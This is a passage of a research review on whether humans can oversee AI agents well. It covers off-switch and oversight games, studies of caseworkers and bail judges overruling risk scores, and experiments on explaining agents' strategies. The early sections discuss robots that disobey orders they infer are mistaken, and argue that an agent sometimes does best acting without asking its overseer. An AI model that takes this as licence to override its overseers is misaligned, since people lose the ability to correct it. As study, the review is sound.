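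A robot that always obeys carries out every mistaken order, but one that infers the human's preferences from many past orders can notice when the latest doesn't fit. If a manager has sent the delivery robot away from the stairs on a hundred dry mornings and today sends it past them, the order may well be a mistake. Milli and colleagues prove that, if the robot's model is correct, the best inferring robot never does worse on average than an obedient one, and does better whenever the human is not perfectly rational. The worse the human's orders, the more the robot can gain from inference in the long run, though it also learns more slowly from them. As it learns, it obeys less often, until it follows only the orders that are best.

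This changes when the robot's model leaves out something the human cares about. Suppose the manager sends the robot past the stairs because the long corridor is wet. A robot that cannot detect water takes the order for a mistake, disobeys, and drives into the puddle. In simulations with ten possible actions at each step, Milli and colleagues found that robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed more than they should, and could do worse than robots that simply obeyed. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features were at first more obedient than they needed to be, but still ended up doing better than the robots that simply obeyed, so including too many features is safer than including too few.

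Milli and colleagues also found a way for a robot to detect that its model is missing features, provided it infers the preferences under which the orders it received would have been most likely. If the model is complete, the preferences inferred from any single order should almost always lead the robot to do what was ordered. So the robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether this holds for each one. If it often doesn't, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations this did better than plain inference when features were missing, and just as well when none were. Robots that infer preferences this way also behave the same even if they misjudge how error-prone the human is.

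Neither model explains how the human knows that the agent is wrong. In the off-switch game the human knows what the action is worth, and in Milli and colleagues' game the human knows the right preferences and sometimes slips. A single number for how randomly the human chooses stands in for skill, attention and knowledge of the agent's errors, which the argument for overruling is about. The models also assume that mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. This assumption fits someone choosing between two cafés better than someone approving code with a hidden security flaw, where the damage may be enormous but the overseer sees no sign of it.

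### Overruling a better-informed agent

Later work drops the assumption that the human knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give each side information that the other lacks. In one example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code it has found was written for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

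| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing is deleted) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person does best to say no on version 1.0 and yes on version 2.0, which averages 1. The pair average 1.75 if the assistant asks only about new code and runs old code without asking, since the worst outcome of running old code is mild. So even when a person is perfectly rational and shares the agent's goals, the agent should sometimes act without giving them the chance to overrule it.

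Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything the other knows, it can decide alone without any loss. For an agent that shares the overseer's goals, this means an overseer is useful only if they know something the agent doesn't. In the example, the person knows the version number, which is a fact about their own computer rather than about how the assistant works. But more knowledge does not always lead to more oversight. In a variant with three versions, the assistant should always ask a person who knows only the first digit of the version number. If the person knows the full number, the assistant does best by asking less often, and the average result improves from 1 to 1.33.

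*The Oversight Game* (2025) adds a payoff penalty for asking and for overseeing. The agent chooses to act or ask, while the human chooses to trust or oversee it. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) combines these penalties with a setting where the human and the agent each have information the other lacks. In Tong's main example, a warehouse operator with no background in robotics supervises a robot arm about to pull an item off a high shelf. The robot's sensors show that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed and that the stack will probably fall. The operator can't see this and knows only that such a proposal is dangerous 30% of the time.

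A safe retrieval is worth 430 to the operator and a dangerous one −840. On average the proposal is worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so the operator allows it. The operator would block it only if the chance of danger were above about 34%. Asking carries a penalty of 100. If the operator would ignore the question, the robot has no reason to ask, and the stack comes down even though the robot had detected the danger.

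The remedy is for both sides to understand that the robot asks only when it has detected danger. The operator then stops the robot whenever it asks. By Tong's calculation, this is worth 96 per proposal on average, after subtracting the penalty for asking, even if there is only a 50% chance that the operator's priorities would favour stopping. The operator has to learn only the robot's rule for asking, which is a small part of its strategy, and nothing about sensors or shelf brackets. The robot drops something or topples the stack in 90% of dangerous retrievals and never in safe ones, so without such a rule the operator could still learn from experience, but only after at least one accident.

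Tong's remedy works only for dangers that the agent has detected, and only if the agent shares the operator's interests. The delivery robot, for example, would never ask about a wet floor, so someone else has to notice it.

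## Professionals who overrule algorithms they do not understand

Many professionals already have to notice what a tool has missed. In parts of the United States, child protection workers and bail judges see a computer's risk score for each case and can overrule it, often without knowing why it is high or low. The overruling argument is that people can recognise an agent's errors only by understanding its strategy. If that is right, workers and judges who don't understand the tool should reject its good scores about as often as its bad ones.

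Scoring tools are agents only in the broad sense, because each score only recommends a decision about one case, and nothing happens until a person decides. A coding agent takes many steps in a row, and an early mistake may look harmless until later steps build on it, so its overseer has to notice problems while the agent is still working. Studies of scoring tools provide little evidence about whether people can do that. They also test whether people can spot errors but not whether they can repair them, because the decision is usually between two options, such as investigating a family or leaving it alone.

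### Catching a faulty score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child maltreatment hotline decide whether each call warrants an investigation. The county holds hundreds of pieces of data on the people involved, such as criminal records and past contact with child welfare services, and workers struggle to use them all systematically. In August 2016, the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which condenses the data into a score from 1 to 20. Two statistical models estimate each child's chances of removal from home and of another call to the hotline, and the worker sees the highest score for any child in the case. If a child's removal score is 18 or more, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

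The county later discovered that database queries were wrongly returning zeros for some of the models' inputs, so a family with a long history could look like a family with none. Most of the displayed scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and the actions they had taken. Their data cover 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017, before and after the tool's introduction.

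Workers took the tool seriously. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after it arrived, but they chose different ones. Among calls whose corrected scores warranted the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

Workers were more likely to overrule mistaken scores, however. They investigated 57% of the cases that displayed the mandatory label by mistake, compared with 66% of all cases that displayed it. This difference was modest, but workers did better with scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. They investigated families that deserved the mandatory label about equally often whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

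The outcomes suggest that these were good choices. When workers sent investigators to under-scored families in the 11-to-15 range, the agency opened a case for more than half of them, compared with 15% of the other families in that range.

Workers managed this without understanding the tool's strategy. It displayed a score without an explanation or the inputs behind it. But workers had the caller's account, which the models did not use, and they could open the county's records, where the family's history was correct. They had also learned to make these decisions from the raw records before there was a score.

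Knowing the models' strategy would probably have added little, because the models were working as designed but received faulty data. A worker who knew every weight would still have had to open the records to find the fault, and the records alone were enough to show a worrying history. De-Arteaga and colleagues are unsure whether displaying the inputs would have helped. Doing so might have exposed the fault, or led workers to trust the summary and stop opening the records.

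The study looked back at past decisions, so the researchers could not vary the conditions to see which ones mattered. It also counted a score as wrong if it differed from the corrected score, which is itself a forecast. A worker who ignored the tool and relied on the records would therefore also appear to catch wrong scores. One finding suggests that workers sometimes did this. They investigated the highest-risk families more often after the tool arrived, but about as often when it failed to flag a family as when it succeeded, so the flag alone cannot explain the rise. Even so, the hotline is the clearest counterexample to the second premise, because workers could tell some bad scores from good ones without knowing how the tool had produced them.

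### Overruling a score that is working

The hotline's tool had a fault that people could detect from the records. The errors of a tool that is working properly are harder to correct, because they involve people who behave in ways their records did not suggest.

Bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city had a tool of this kind. They decide whether people under arrest go free until trial, and by law they may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. The tool scores both risks from 1 to 6, using facts such as age, past convictions and whether the person is on probation. It recommends detaining anyone with the top score for new crime and releasing everyone else, often with regular check-ins. Judges may overrule it for any reason. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges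 decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overruled 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

To find out whether those overrules were any good, the researchers had to separate skill from leniency, because a judge may overrule the tool simply to release more people, without disagreeing about who is riskiest. They therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 84% of defendants, the comparison is with releasing the 84% with the lowest scores, and the better predictor is the one with less misconduct among the people released. However, the judge had detained some of the people the algorithm would release, so nobody can observe how they would have behaved.

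Angelova and colleagues got around this by using the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so all of them saw a similar mix of defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, so the misconduct rate among the people they released is close to what it would have been if that whole group had been released. For each group, the researchers plotted the judges' release rates against the misconduct rates among the people they released, drew a line through the points, and read off the misconduct rate at 100% release. It was 13.8% for defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing and 14.7% for all defendants. A judge who chose at random whom to release would also get 14.7%. Repeating this at other score cutoffs gave the algorithm's expected misconduct rate at every release rate the judges used.

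By this measure, about 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and 69% did worse than random choice, though the second figure is uncertain, with a standard error of 14 points. The comparison with the algorithm is more certain, and gave similar results when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent ones. On average, the judges' decisions raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. Among the people they released, 15.9% missed court or were arrested again. If they had released everyone, that rate would have been lower, at about 14.7%, but total misconduct would have risen from 13.2 to about 14.7 people per 100 defendants because more people would have been free.

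The other 10% beat the algorithm. Estimates for individual judges are too noisy to rank them, so the researchers divided them into a weaker group, who very probably did worse than the algorithm, and a stronger group containing the rest. The two groups overruled the algorithm about equally often, had similar years of experience, and used the algorithm's inputs in much the same way. But former police officers were less likely to be in the stronger group.

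The stronger and weaker judges differed in how they used information the algorithm did not have. The researchers trained a program to predict each group's decisions from the algorithm's inputs alone, so it copied the judges' habits without anything else they had noticed. The stronger judges did better than their copy and the weaker judges did worse than theirs, so the extra information improved the stronger judges' decisions and harmed the weaker ones'.

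The weaker judges made poorer use of the reports they read before each hearing. They were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicts misconduct well. They paid less attention to warnings from court staff, such as a threat to a victim, which do predict it. After a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, the weaker judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the stronger judges' rate barely moved. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the stronger ones said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and ability to pay, and less to race.

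Poor overruling also occurs outside this court. Angelova and colleagues cite similar findings about managers who overrule hiring recommendations and doctors who depart from guidelines for an irregular heartbeat. Sele and Chugunova (2022) found in *Putting a Human in the Loop* that people were more willing to use an algorithm's recommendations if they could adjust them, but that their adjustments made the final decisions worse.

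But judges do not always do worse than algorithms. In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, judges saw a different risk tool's recommendation in only some cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. Seeing the recommendation did not make the judges' decisions more accurate, but following it every time would have made them less accurate, mainly because the tool recommended cash bail for too many people who would have stayed out of trouble without it. The researchers offer these interim results mainly to illustrate their method, but the results suggest that the 90% figure depends partly on the quality of the tool and cannot describe judges in general.

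### Using a score without following it

A trial in Colorado shows a more successful way to use a score. In one large county, teams of about five social workers decide which reported families to investigate. For 17 months from November 2020, they could see a risk score for only some families, chosen at random. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) followed the 4,681 children involved through the state's hospital records.

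The score runs from 1 to 20 and predicts whether a child will enter foster care within two years. It depends mostly on the family's past contact with child protection services and does not use the new allegation. Workers knew what went into the score and what it predicted, but received no explanation of why a particular child scored high or low. Their training included cases where following the score would be a mistake. For example, a clear allegation of sexual abuse must lead to an investigation even if the child has no history, while an allegation that doesn't meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect should not lead to one even if the child has a long history.

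Children whose scores were available to the teams later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. They also did slightly better, by 0.05 standard deviations, on an index of six kinds of hospital visit that can be signs of maltreatment. This evidence is only suggestive. If the tool had no effect, chance would still produce a difference this large about 7% of the time for injuries and about 5% of the time for the index. The researchers chose the six kinds of visit in advance but decided later how to combine them.

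The teams achieved this by choosing better among children with similar scores. They investigated about 30% of children with or without the tool, and in both groups a high score made an investigation hardly any more likely. With the tool, investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% without it, and the children whom teams decided not to investigate came to less harm afterwards.

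The best evidence about overruling comes from children with the top score of 20 whom the teams chose not to investigate. Later harm to these children was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams had not seen the score, but only 0.1 above when teams had seen it and still chose not to investigate. So the teams were usually right to go against the score, although this comparison involves few children and is only suggestive.

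The teams' notes suggest how they did it. When they had the score, teams mentioned siblings and custody more often, and for families with a longer history they more often used words such as "new" and "prior". Grimon and Mills think that the score saved workers from piecing together a family's past, so they could concentrate on whether the latest report showed a change. The benefit came almost entirely from complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty.

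The algorithm alone decided no family's case in the trial, so Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the county had simply investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even on assumptions that favour the algorithm, it would have done no better than the teams that used it, unless investigations reduce harm by an implausibly large amount. The difference between the two results is not statistically significant. The trial is therefore good evidence that the score helped the teams, but weaker evidence that being free to overrule it helped them.

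### Would knowing more about the tool have helped?

The bail judges knew more about their tool than the hotline workers could learn from theirs. They saw only the two summary scores and a recommendation, but all of them had been trained in the scoring system and had every input needed to work out the detailed scores themselves. This makes the comparison a problem for the argument about overruling.

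| | What people knew about the tool | Relevant information the tool lacked | How overruling went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline workers | The score, without its inputs or an explanation | The call, and correct records | They rejected wrong scores more often than right ones |
| Bail judges | The scoring system and all its inputs | Details of the charge, mental health, warnings from staff | Most did worse than the algorithm |
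| Colorado teams | The inputs and the prediction, without reasons for each score | The new allegation | Probably at least as well as the algorithm alone |

All three groups had relevant information that the tool lacked, so having such information is not enough to overrule it well. People must also be able to pick it out and give it the right weight. The hotline and Colorado workers had a report about the child's present situation, which is central to the decision. The judges had a mixture of useful facts and distractions, and most could not tell them apart. They also decided alone, usually before a hearing of less than five minutes, while the Colorado teams discussed each family until they agreed.

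The hotline workers also faced an easier test than the judges, who had to predict people's behavior more accurately than a working score. The workers had to avoid being misled by a broken one. If researchers compared the workers with a repaired tool, some of their overrules might look bad too.

A better grasp of the algorithm's inputs would have helped the weaker judges little. Their misconduct rate was 3.5 percentage points above the algorithm's, and their habits in using its inputs accounted for only about 0.7 points of that, with a wide margin of error. One error did involve misusing an input. Both stronger and weaker judges were 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release someone on probation or parole than someone else with the same score. The score already takes probation and parole into account, so the judges were partly counting the same fact twice. Someone who understood the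 score and kept this in mind would avoid the error, but the judges had the information they needed and made it anyway.

The judges might have done even worse without the training. Nobody measured how well each judge understood the scoring, so the stronger ones may have understood it better. Grimon and Mills credit some of the Colorado teams' success to knowing what went into their score. This is plausible, because a worker who knows that the score leaves out the new allegation knows to concentrate on that allegation. But this is a very small part of the tool's strategy, and a manager could explain it in a sentence. To settle the matter, a study would have to give some people, chosen at random, more knowledge of the tool than others. None of the three studies did this, though laboratory studies of explanations attempt it.

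Angelova and colleagues suggest telling judges which facts outside the algorithm to use and which to ignore, and giving them regular feedback about released defendants who missed court or were arrested again. Both would teach judges about defendants rather than the scoring system. At the hotline, the workers who caught the faulty scores had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start with the score on the screen would learn to read the records well enough to do the same, but they cannot tell from their data.

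## Whether people learn an agent's strategy from explanations

Most laboratory experiments on explanations use a small agent trained by reinforcement learning to play a simple game. All participants see some of the agent's behaviour, and a randomly chosen group also gets an explanation of it. The researchers then test what each group knows about the agent. This directly tests the third premise of the overruling argument, that people can come to understand an agent's strategy.

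People who watch an agent see only the action it chooses, not how close the other actions came to being chosen or what counted against them. Many of these agents learn to estimate the total future reward that will follow from taking action *a* in situation *s*, written *Q*(*s*, *a*), and take the action with the highest estimate. The delivery robot's penalty points are a hand-made version of such estimates.

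### Describing the strategy

*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) tested two common types of explanation. One was the *saliency map*, a picture of the scene in which the parts that most affect the agent's estimates are brightest. To make one, the researchers changed one feature of the scene at a time, such as an object's health or whether it was friend or foe, and recorded how much the estimates changed. On a saliency map for the delivery robot, the staircase would be bright, because removing it lowers the robot's estimate for the short corridor from 12 to 6. A puddle would be black, because it doesn't affect the robot's estimates.

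*Reward-decomposition bars* split the agent's estimate into types of gain and loss. The agent learns a separate estimate *Q*ᶜ for each type of reward *c*, and adds them up to choose an action:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *Q*ᶜ(*s*, *a*), summed over all types *c*

Each of these estimates appears as a bar. The delivery robot's short corridor would have a bar of −6 for distance and another of −6 for stairs, while the long corridor would have a single bar of −10 for distance. A person who compared them would see that the robot accepts a longer trip to avoid the stairs.

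The participants were 124 people recruited at Oregon State University, none of whom was majoring in computer science or had taken a course in AI. In sessions of about two hours, they watched an agent play a simplified strategy game. The agent controlled a tank in the middle of four quadrants and chose what to attack. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when it or its allies took damage. One group saw saliency maps after each decision, another saw reward bars, a third saw both and a fourth saw neither. After 14 decisions, participants described the agent's method in their own words, and the researchers marked the descriptions out of 100, with small bonuses and deductions.

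Only the group given both explanations scored significantly higher than the group given neither. The published variance figures imply a gap of about 23 marks, or three-quarters of a standard deviation. That is a sizeable effect, but marks also varied widely within each group, and the explanations account for only about an eighth of the variation across the two groups.

Participants could get full marks without a deep understanding of the agent. They only had to write that it acted consistently, tried to maximise its score, attacked enemies rather than allies, and preferred large, healthy targets. They could have guessed some of this from the rules of the game. The agent also had a less obvious quirk, which the researchers called paranoia. During training, it sometimes acted at random and so sometimes attacked its own side. The trained agent no longer did this, but its estimates still included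 heavy losses from such accidents. Only eight of the 124 participants noticed this flaw. All eight had seen reward bars, so the bars could reveal the flaw, but very few people noticed it.

Another kind of explanation is the *counterfactual image*, a picture of the situation altered just enough that the agent would have acted differently. For example, if Pac-Man takes a detour to a pill but goes straight there in an altered picture without a ghost, the ghost was probably the reason for the detour. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) makes these images with a neural network that learns to turn scenes where the agent does one thing into scenes where it does another.

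Huber and colleagues tested the counterfactual images on three Pac-Man agents trained with different rewards. One mostly chased blue ghosts, which were worth many points, one went for power pills, and one tried to stay away from ghosts. Participants saw five important moments from each agent's play and picked the objects that mattered most to its strategy. People who also saw the counterfactual images scored 1.65 out of 3 on average, compared with 0.8 for people who saw only the moments. The researchers compare this result with two earlier studies that used similar tests. People shown reward-decomposition bars scored 60% of the maximum and benefited from the bars, while people shown saliency maps scored 37%, no better than people without the maps.

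There are two reasons for caution about the counterfactual images. First, when the researchers fed the altered images back to the three agents, the agents chose the intended action only 46% to 59% of the time, so many of the images misrepresented what would change an agent's behaviour. Second, the researchers recruited 30 people for each group but excluded seven from the group given these images and none from the group without them. People could be excluded for never looking at the images, and leaving out people who ignore an explanation makes it seem more useful than it would be in practice.

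Participants then had to use their knowledge to choose which of two agents should play for them, either to score points or to survive. The images made no significant difference. Huber and colleagues think people lacked the knowledge of Pac-Man they needed. Many assume that an agent that survives longer will score more, but one that takes risks to catch blue ghosts can score more even if it dies sooner. Even someone who knows what each agent is aiming for needs to know the game to judge which one suits the goal.

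### Predicting the next action

Before each of the agent's 14 decisions, participants in the tank game also had to guess what it would attack. They saw the explanation only after guessing, so a good guess depended on what they had learned from earlier decisions. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues' *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), a shorter paper on the same experiment, reports that accuracy varied from one decision to the next but "showed no learning effect" in any group.

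At three of the decisions, people given both explanations guessed worst and people given none guessed best. One person with both tried to combine several factors, including the idea that the agent attacked enemies with more health, and guessed wrong. Someone with no explanation guessed right by picking the enemy with the least health. A preference for enemies with more health was one of the four ideas that earned full marks for a description of the strategy, so a description could be broadly right and still mislead people about a particular case.

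People sometimes guessed the agent's choices less accurately than chance. At two decisions, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and in every group fewer than a quarter of people guessed correctly. At another, 77% guessed wrong, many because they expected the agent to attack an enemy tank that threatened a friendly city. The agent ignored tanks unless there was no other enemy, and none of its six reward types covered them. People who had seen reward bars did better at this decision, but most still guessed wrong. At four other decisions, at least 75% of people without any explanation guessed correctly, so explanations had little room to improve people's guesses.

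People apply an explanation to a new situation when they have only one thing to remember. In Alabdulkarim and colleagues' grid game, participants guessed whether an agent would go up or down to avoid dangerous coloured shapes. The program chose which shapes were dangerous after each participant's first guess, so that the guess was always wrong and everyone started with a mistake to correct. The researchers then showed participants two more maps and asked which way the agent would go.

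To produce the explanations, the researchers trained extra networks alongside the agent, each learning how strongly one kind of reward or penalty influenced the agent's estimates in each place. A program compared the agent's route with the alternative and described the difference in words, for example that going down would take the agent near the dangerous blue obstacles. Of the 21 people who read these descriptions, 18 guessed right on both later maps, compared with 11 of the 20 who saw only what the agent did. Random guessing would be right on both maps a quarter of the time.

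Two other groups saw the agent's estimates directly. Of those shown a coloured map, 63% guessed right both times, as did 67% of those shown an average for each route. People given the sentences did better, but with about 20 people in each group the difference was not statistically significant. They did significantly better than people given no explanation. The sentences also named the colour to avoid, which was the one fact people needed for the next map. For a richer game with 15 kinds of reward and penalty, Alabdulkarim and colleagues checked that the extra networks matched the agent's own estimates, but did not report testing whether people could predict the agent.

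When a strategy is simple enough, researchers can show people all of it. In a *decision tree*, a person starts at the top and answers questions about the situation, such as whether another car is close ahead. Each answer leads to another question and finally to an action. *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2024) used a simulated car that followed a tree three levels deep to drive on a three-lane motorway. Each of the 231 participants received the strategy in one of four forms: the tree, a text generated from it, a simplified text with a clearer layout, or a short computer program. They watched four clips of the car and predicted its next few moves, first without the explanation and then with it.

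People who had the tree did best. After adjusting for their earlier performance, they answered about 1.1 more of the four questions correctly than people with the generated text, and about 1.3 more than people with the simplified text. But people rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree or the program. One participant who received the program called it "functionally useless". The tree's advantage over the simplified text was smaller among people with little computer science experience, who made up most of the sample.

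Everyone had an explanation the second time, so the experiment compares ways of presenting a strategy but cannot separate the benefit of an explanation from that of practice. It also shows that people can prefer an explanation that teaches them less. In the Pac-Man experiment, people with counterfactual images scored higher but were no more satisfied than those without them. A company that chose explanations by asking its users which they liked could easily choose one that teaches them less.

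### Finding the cause of a failure

People might not need to predict everything an agent does if they can work out why it went wrong. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, tested this with a robot that made coffee in a small simulated world. The recipes used odd ingredients such as lava, so participants could not rely on what they knew about coffee. The robot learned in a world that never changed. The researchers then removed, moved or obstructed an object to make the robot fail or work inefficiently.

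Their explanation uses a *world model*, a network that predicts how an action will change the agent's surroundings. The researchers added a second network that works backwards. It takes the action the robot should have taken and the result that action would have had, and generates a picture of how the scene would have had to look for the robot to take that action. For example, if a machine is missing from the kitchen, the picture might show the kitchen with the machine in place.

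All 70 participants watched videos of four failures and saw four still images from each. With each image, 37 of them also saw a picture of the scene the robot "expected". Participants then named the cause by choosing one of four objects and one of four things that might have happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being correct.

| What the researchers did | Correct with the pictures | Correct without |
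|---|---|---|
| Moved an object the robot needed | 86% | 33% |
| Removed an object the robot needed | 84% | 42% |
| Obstructed an object the robot needed | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an object the robot did not need | 27% | 3% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

This is one of the largest gains in any of these experiments. People took about three and a half minutes per failure with or without the pictures, and those who had them reported a lower mental load. In the tank game, by contrast, people who saw reward bars found their explanations more demanding than people who saw only saliency maps did. Having both explanations added more time than the sum of what each added alone.

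But the coffee task was easier than overseeing a robot would be. Participants knew that something had gone wrong and that someone had tampered with the scene. While they answered, they could compare pictures of the actual scene and the one the robot had learned. An overseer would first have to notice the failure, and might not have a list of possible causes that included the right one.

The last kind of failure shows the most about whether people learned the robot's strategy. The robot had come to depend on an object unrelated to the recipe. This dependence was peculiar to the robot, so knowing how to make the coffee would not help anyone find it. The pictures helped, but only 10 of the 37 people who had them found the cause.

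The researchers had also deliberately made the robot unusually brittle so that it would fail in a simple world. Its backward-working network learned from the same experience as the robot, and Singh and colleagues warn that the network may predict poorly in situations very different from those the robot usually explored. An overseer might most need an explanation in those situations.

### How much people learn

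Four of these experiments compared giving people an explanation with giving them none, and all four found some benefit on at least one test. The strength of this evidence for learning depends partly on whether people could still see the explanation when they answered.

| Experiment | Task | Result | Explanation in view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Name the cause of a failure | 65% correct, compared with 27% without | Yes |
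| Huber and colleagues | Pick the objects that matter to an agent | 55% of the maximum score, compared with 27% without | Yes |
| Tambwekar and Gombolay | Predict a car's next moves | About 1.2 more right out of 4 with a tree than with text | Yes |
| Alabdulkarim and colleagues | Predict up or down on two new maps | 86% right both times, compared with 55% without | No |
| Anderson and colleagues | Predict a tank's next target, 14 times | No consistent gain | No |

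When people can see an explanation, they only have to read it correctly and apply it. This skill is useful because an overseer may well have an explanation on the screen when making a decision. But when no explanation is available, or there is no time to read one, people must remember what they learned and apply it to a new case. The two experiments that tested this had conflicting results, probably because people had to remember much more in one than in the other. In the grid game, they needed only one fact about colour, while in the tank game the right answer depended on a trade-off between the health, size and allegiance of several objects and the tank's own health.

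Even the tank game is much simpler than real software. Anderson and colleagues built it because the commercial strategy game StarCraft II offers around 10²⁶ possible actions, too many for a controlled experiment. The motorway car's whole strategy fitted into a small diagram because the researchers had chosen it from a collection of strategies that people had specified. Each Pac-Man agent's strategy depended mainly on one kind of object. A coding agent such as Claude Code can take far more kinds of action than any of these, and nobody can draw its strategy as a tree three levels deep. A two-hour session did not make people better at predicting a tank that chose among four quadrants, so a similar session is unlikely to teach them a coding agent's strategy.

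However, two hours is short. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that 14 decisions may have been too few, and some other experiments took only 10 to 20 minutes. An engineer who works with a coding agent every day for months sees thousands of its decisions and has good reason to pay attention. Tambwekar and Gombolay suggest that experiments over several days might show people adapting to explanations they dislike at first. Short experiments could therefore underestimate what people learn from long experience, although using simple games could have the opposite effect when the results are applied to complicated agents.

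The third premise is therefore true of strategies that a person can describe in a sentence or a small diagram, but unproven for the agents that people most want to oversee. The experiments also don't show that the fourth premise follows from the third, because none of these tasks required people to tell the agent's bad actions from its good ones.

### When the agent changes

What an overseer has learned about an agent's strategy may become outdated as soon as developers update the agent. For example, an engineer who has learned where one version of Claude makes mistakes cannot assume that the next version will fail in the same places.

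A small change inside an agent can change its behaviour a lot, because the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, however narrow the lead. Suppose an engineer lowers the delivery robot's penalty for a square beside the stairs from 3 points to 1, while the real danger stays the same. The robot now loses 6 + (2 × 1) = 8 points in the short corridor instead of 12. It still loses 10 in the long one, so it now takes the short one every time, and anyone who had learned to expect the long one is always wrong.

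The office manager's rule of stopping the robot on mopping mornings is also out of date, because the new robot is right on those mornings and wrong on dry days. If the manager keeps following it, they will stop only good deliveries and miss every error.

An update that improves the agent can cause a similar problem. If the engineer keeps the penalty unchanged but adds a camera that can detect water, the robot will choose the better corridor every time. If the manager still stops it on mopping mornings, every stop will do harm.

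Someone who knew the old robot's reasons, and was told what had changed, could redo the calculation with the new penalty and work out where the robot would now go. This is an advantage of understanding a strategy over remembering a list of errors, but it depends on an engineer being able to state the change in a sentence. When developers retrain a neural network, they may alter millions of numbers at once, and nobody can redo that calculation in their head. A porter's knowledge of corridors, stairs and wet floors is as useful after the update as it was before.

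Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, studied whether people can tell if an update has made an agent better or worse. Their agent moved around a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. It gained 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 for a red ball, 3 for lava and 0.1 for each step. Participants watched the agent play and marked the moves they would have made differently. From a set of agents trained in advance, the program then chose the one that best matched those corrections and offered it as the update. Participants did this five times.

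An agent that matches someone's corrections on one board may still do worse on others, so an update could make it worse. The researchers told participants this explicitly, but people still tended to assume that their feedback had helped. Solomon and colleagues cite earlier studies in which users kept or increased their trust in a system after an update, whether or not it had improved.

The experiment compared four ways of presenting an update. One group received only a notice that the agent had changed. The others watched the old and new agents side by side on the board where they had given feedback, on a random board, or on the board where the two agents' scores differed most. Demonstrations on this last board significantly improved people's ability to tell whether an update had helped or harmed the agent, reduced their bias towards assuming it had helped, and led them to trust the agent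 more appropriately.

This result is promising because people needed to see only where the strategy had changed after each update, instead of relearning all of it. However, the researchers could find the most informative board only because they had an exact formula for what counted as a good result. A developer with such a formula could test both versions and tell users which one was better. Most real work has no such formula, which is why a person has to judge the agent.

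Developers could instead look for situations where the old and new agents act differently. Earlier research that Solomon and colleagues build on proposed this method for comparing agents. It requires no formula for a good result, but the person watching must know the task to decide which of the two actions is better.

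## Whether explanations help people overrule at the right moments

The fourth premise of the overruling argument is that people who understand an agent better overrule it better. To test this, researchers have to show people a mix of right and wrong proposals and record which they accept. In most of these experiments, a program recommends an answer, and researchers compare people who see only the answer with people who also see an explanation.

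### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Without explanations, people accept 64 of the 80 right answers and overrule 12 of the 20 wrong ones, so they finish with 76 right. Explanations make them more trusting, so they accept 72 of the right answers but overrule only 8 of the wrong ones, and finish with 80. The four-point rise in accuracy hides a fall in the share of errors they catch, from 60% to 40%, and they could have scored 80 by accepting every answer.

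In some early experiments, explanations may have improved people's accuracy by making them agree with the AI more often. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, looked at eight studies in which explanations had made people more accurate. In all eight, the AI alone did better than a person working with it. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. When an AI is that much more accurate than the people using it, anything that makes them agree with it more often will raise their accuracy.

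Counting only overreliance, the acceptance of wrong answers, is just as misleading. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment that pushed people to think harder, for example by making them wait for the explanation. Participants accepted fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. Researchers therefore need to report separately what people do when the AI is right and when it is wrong.

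### Explanations that persuade

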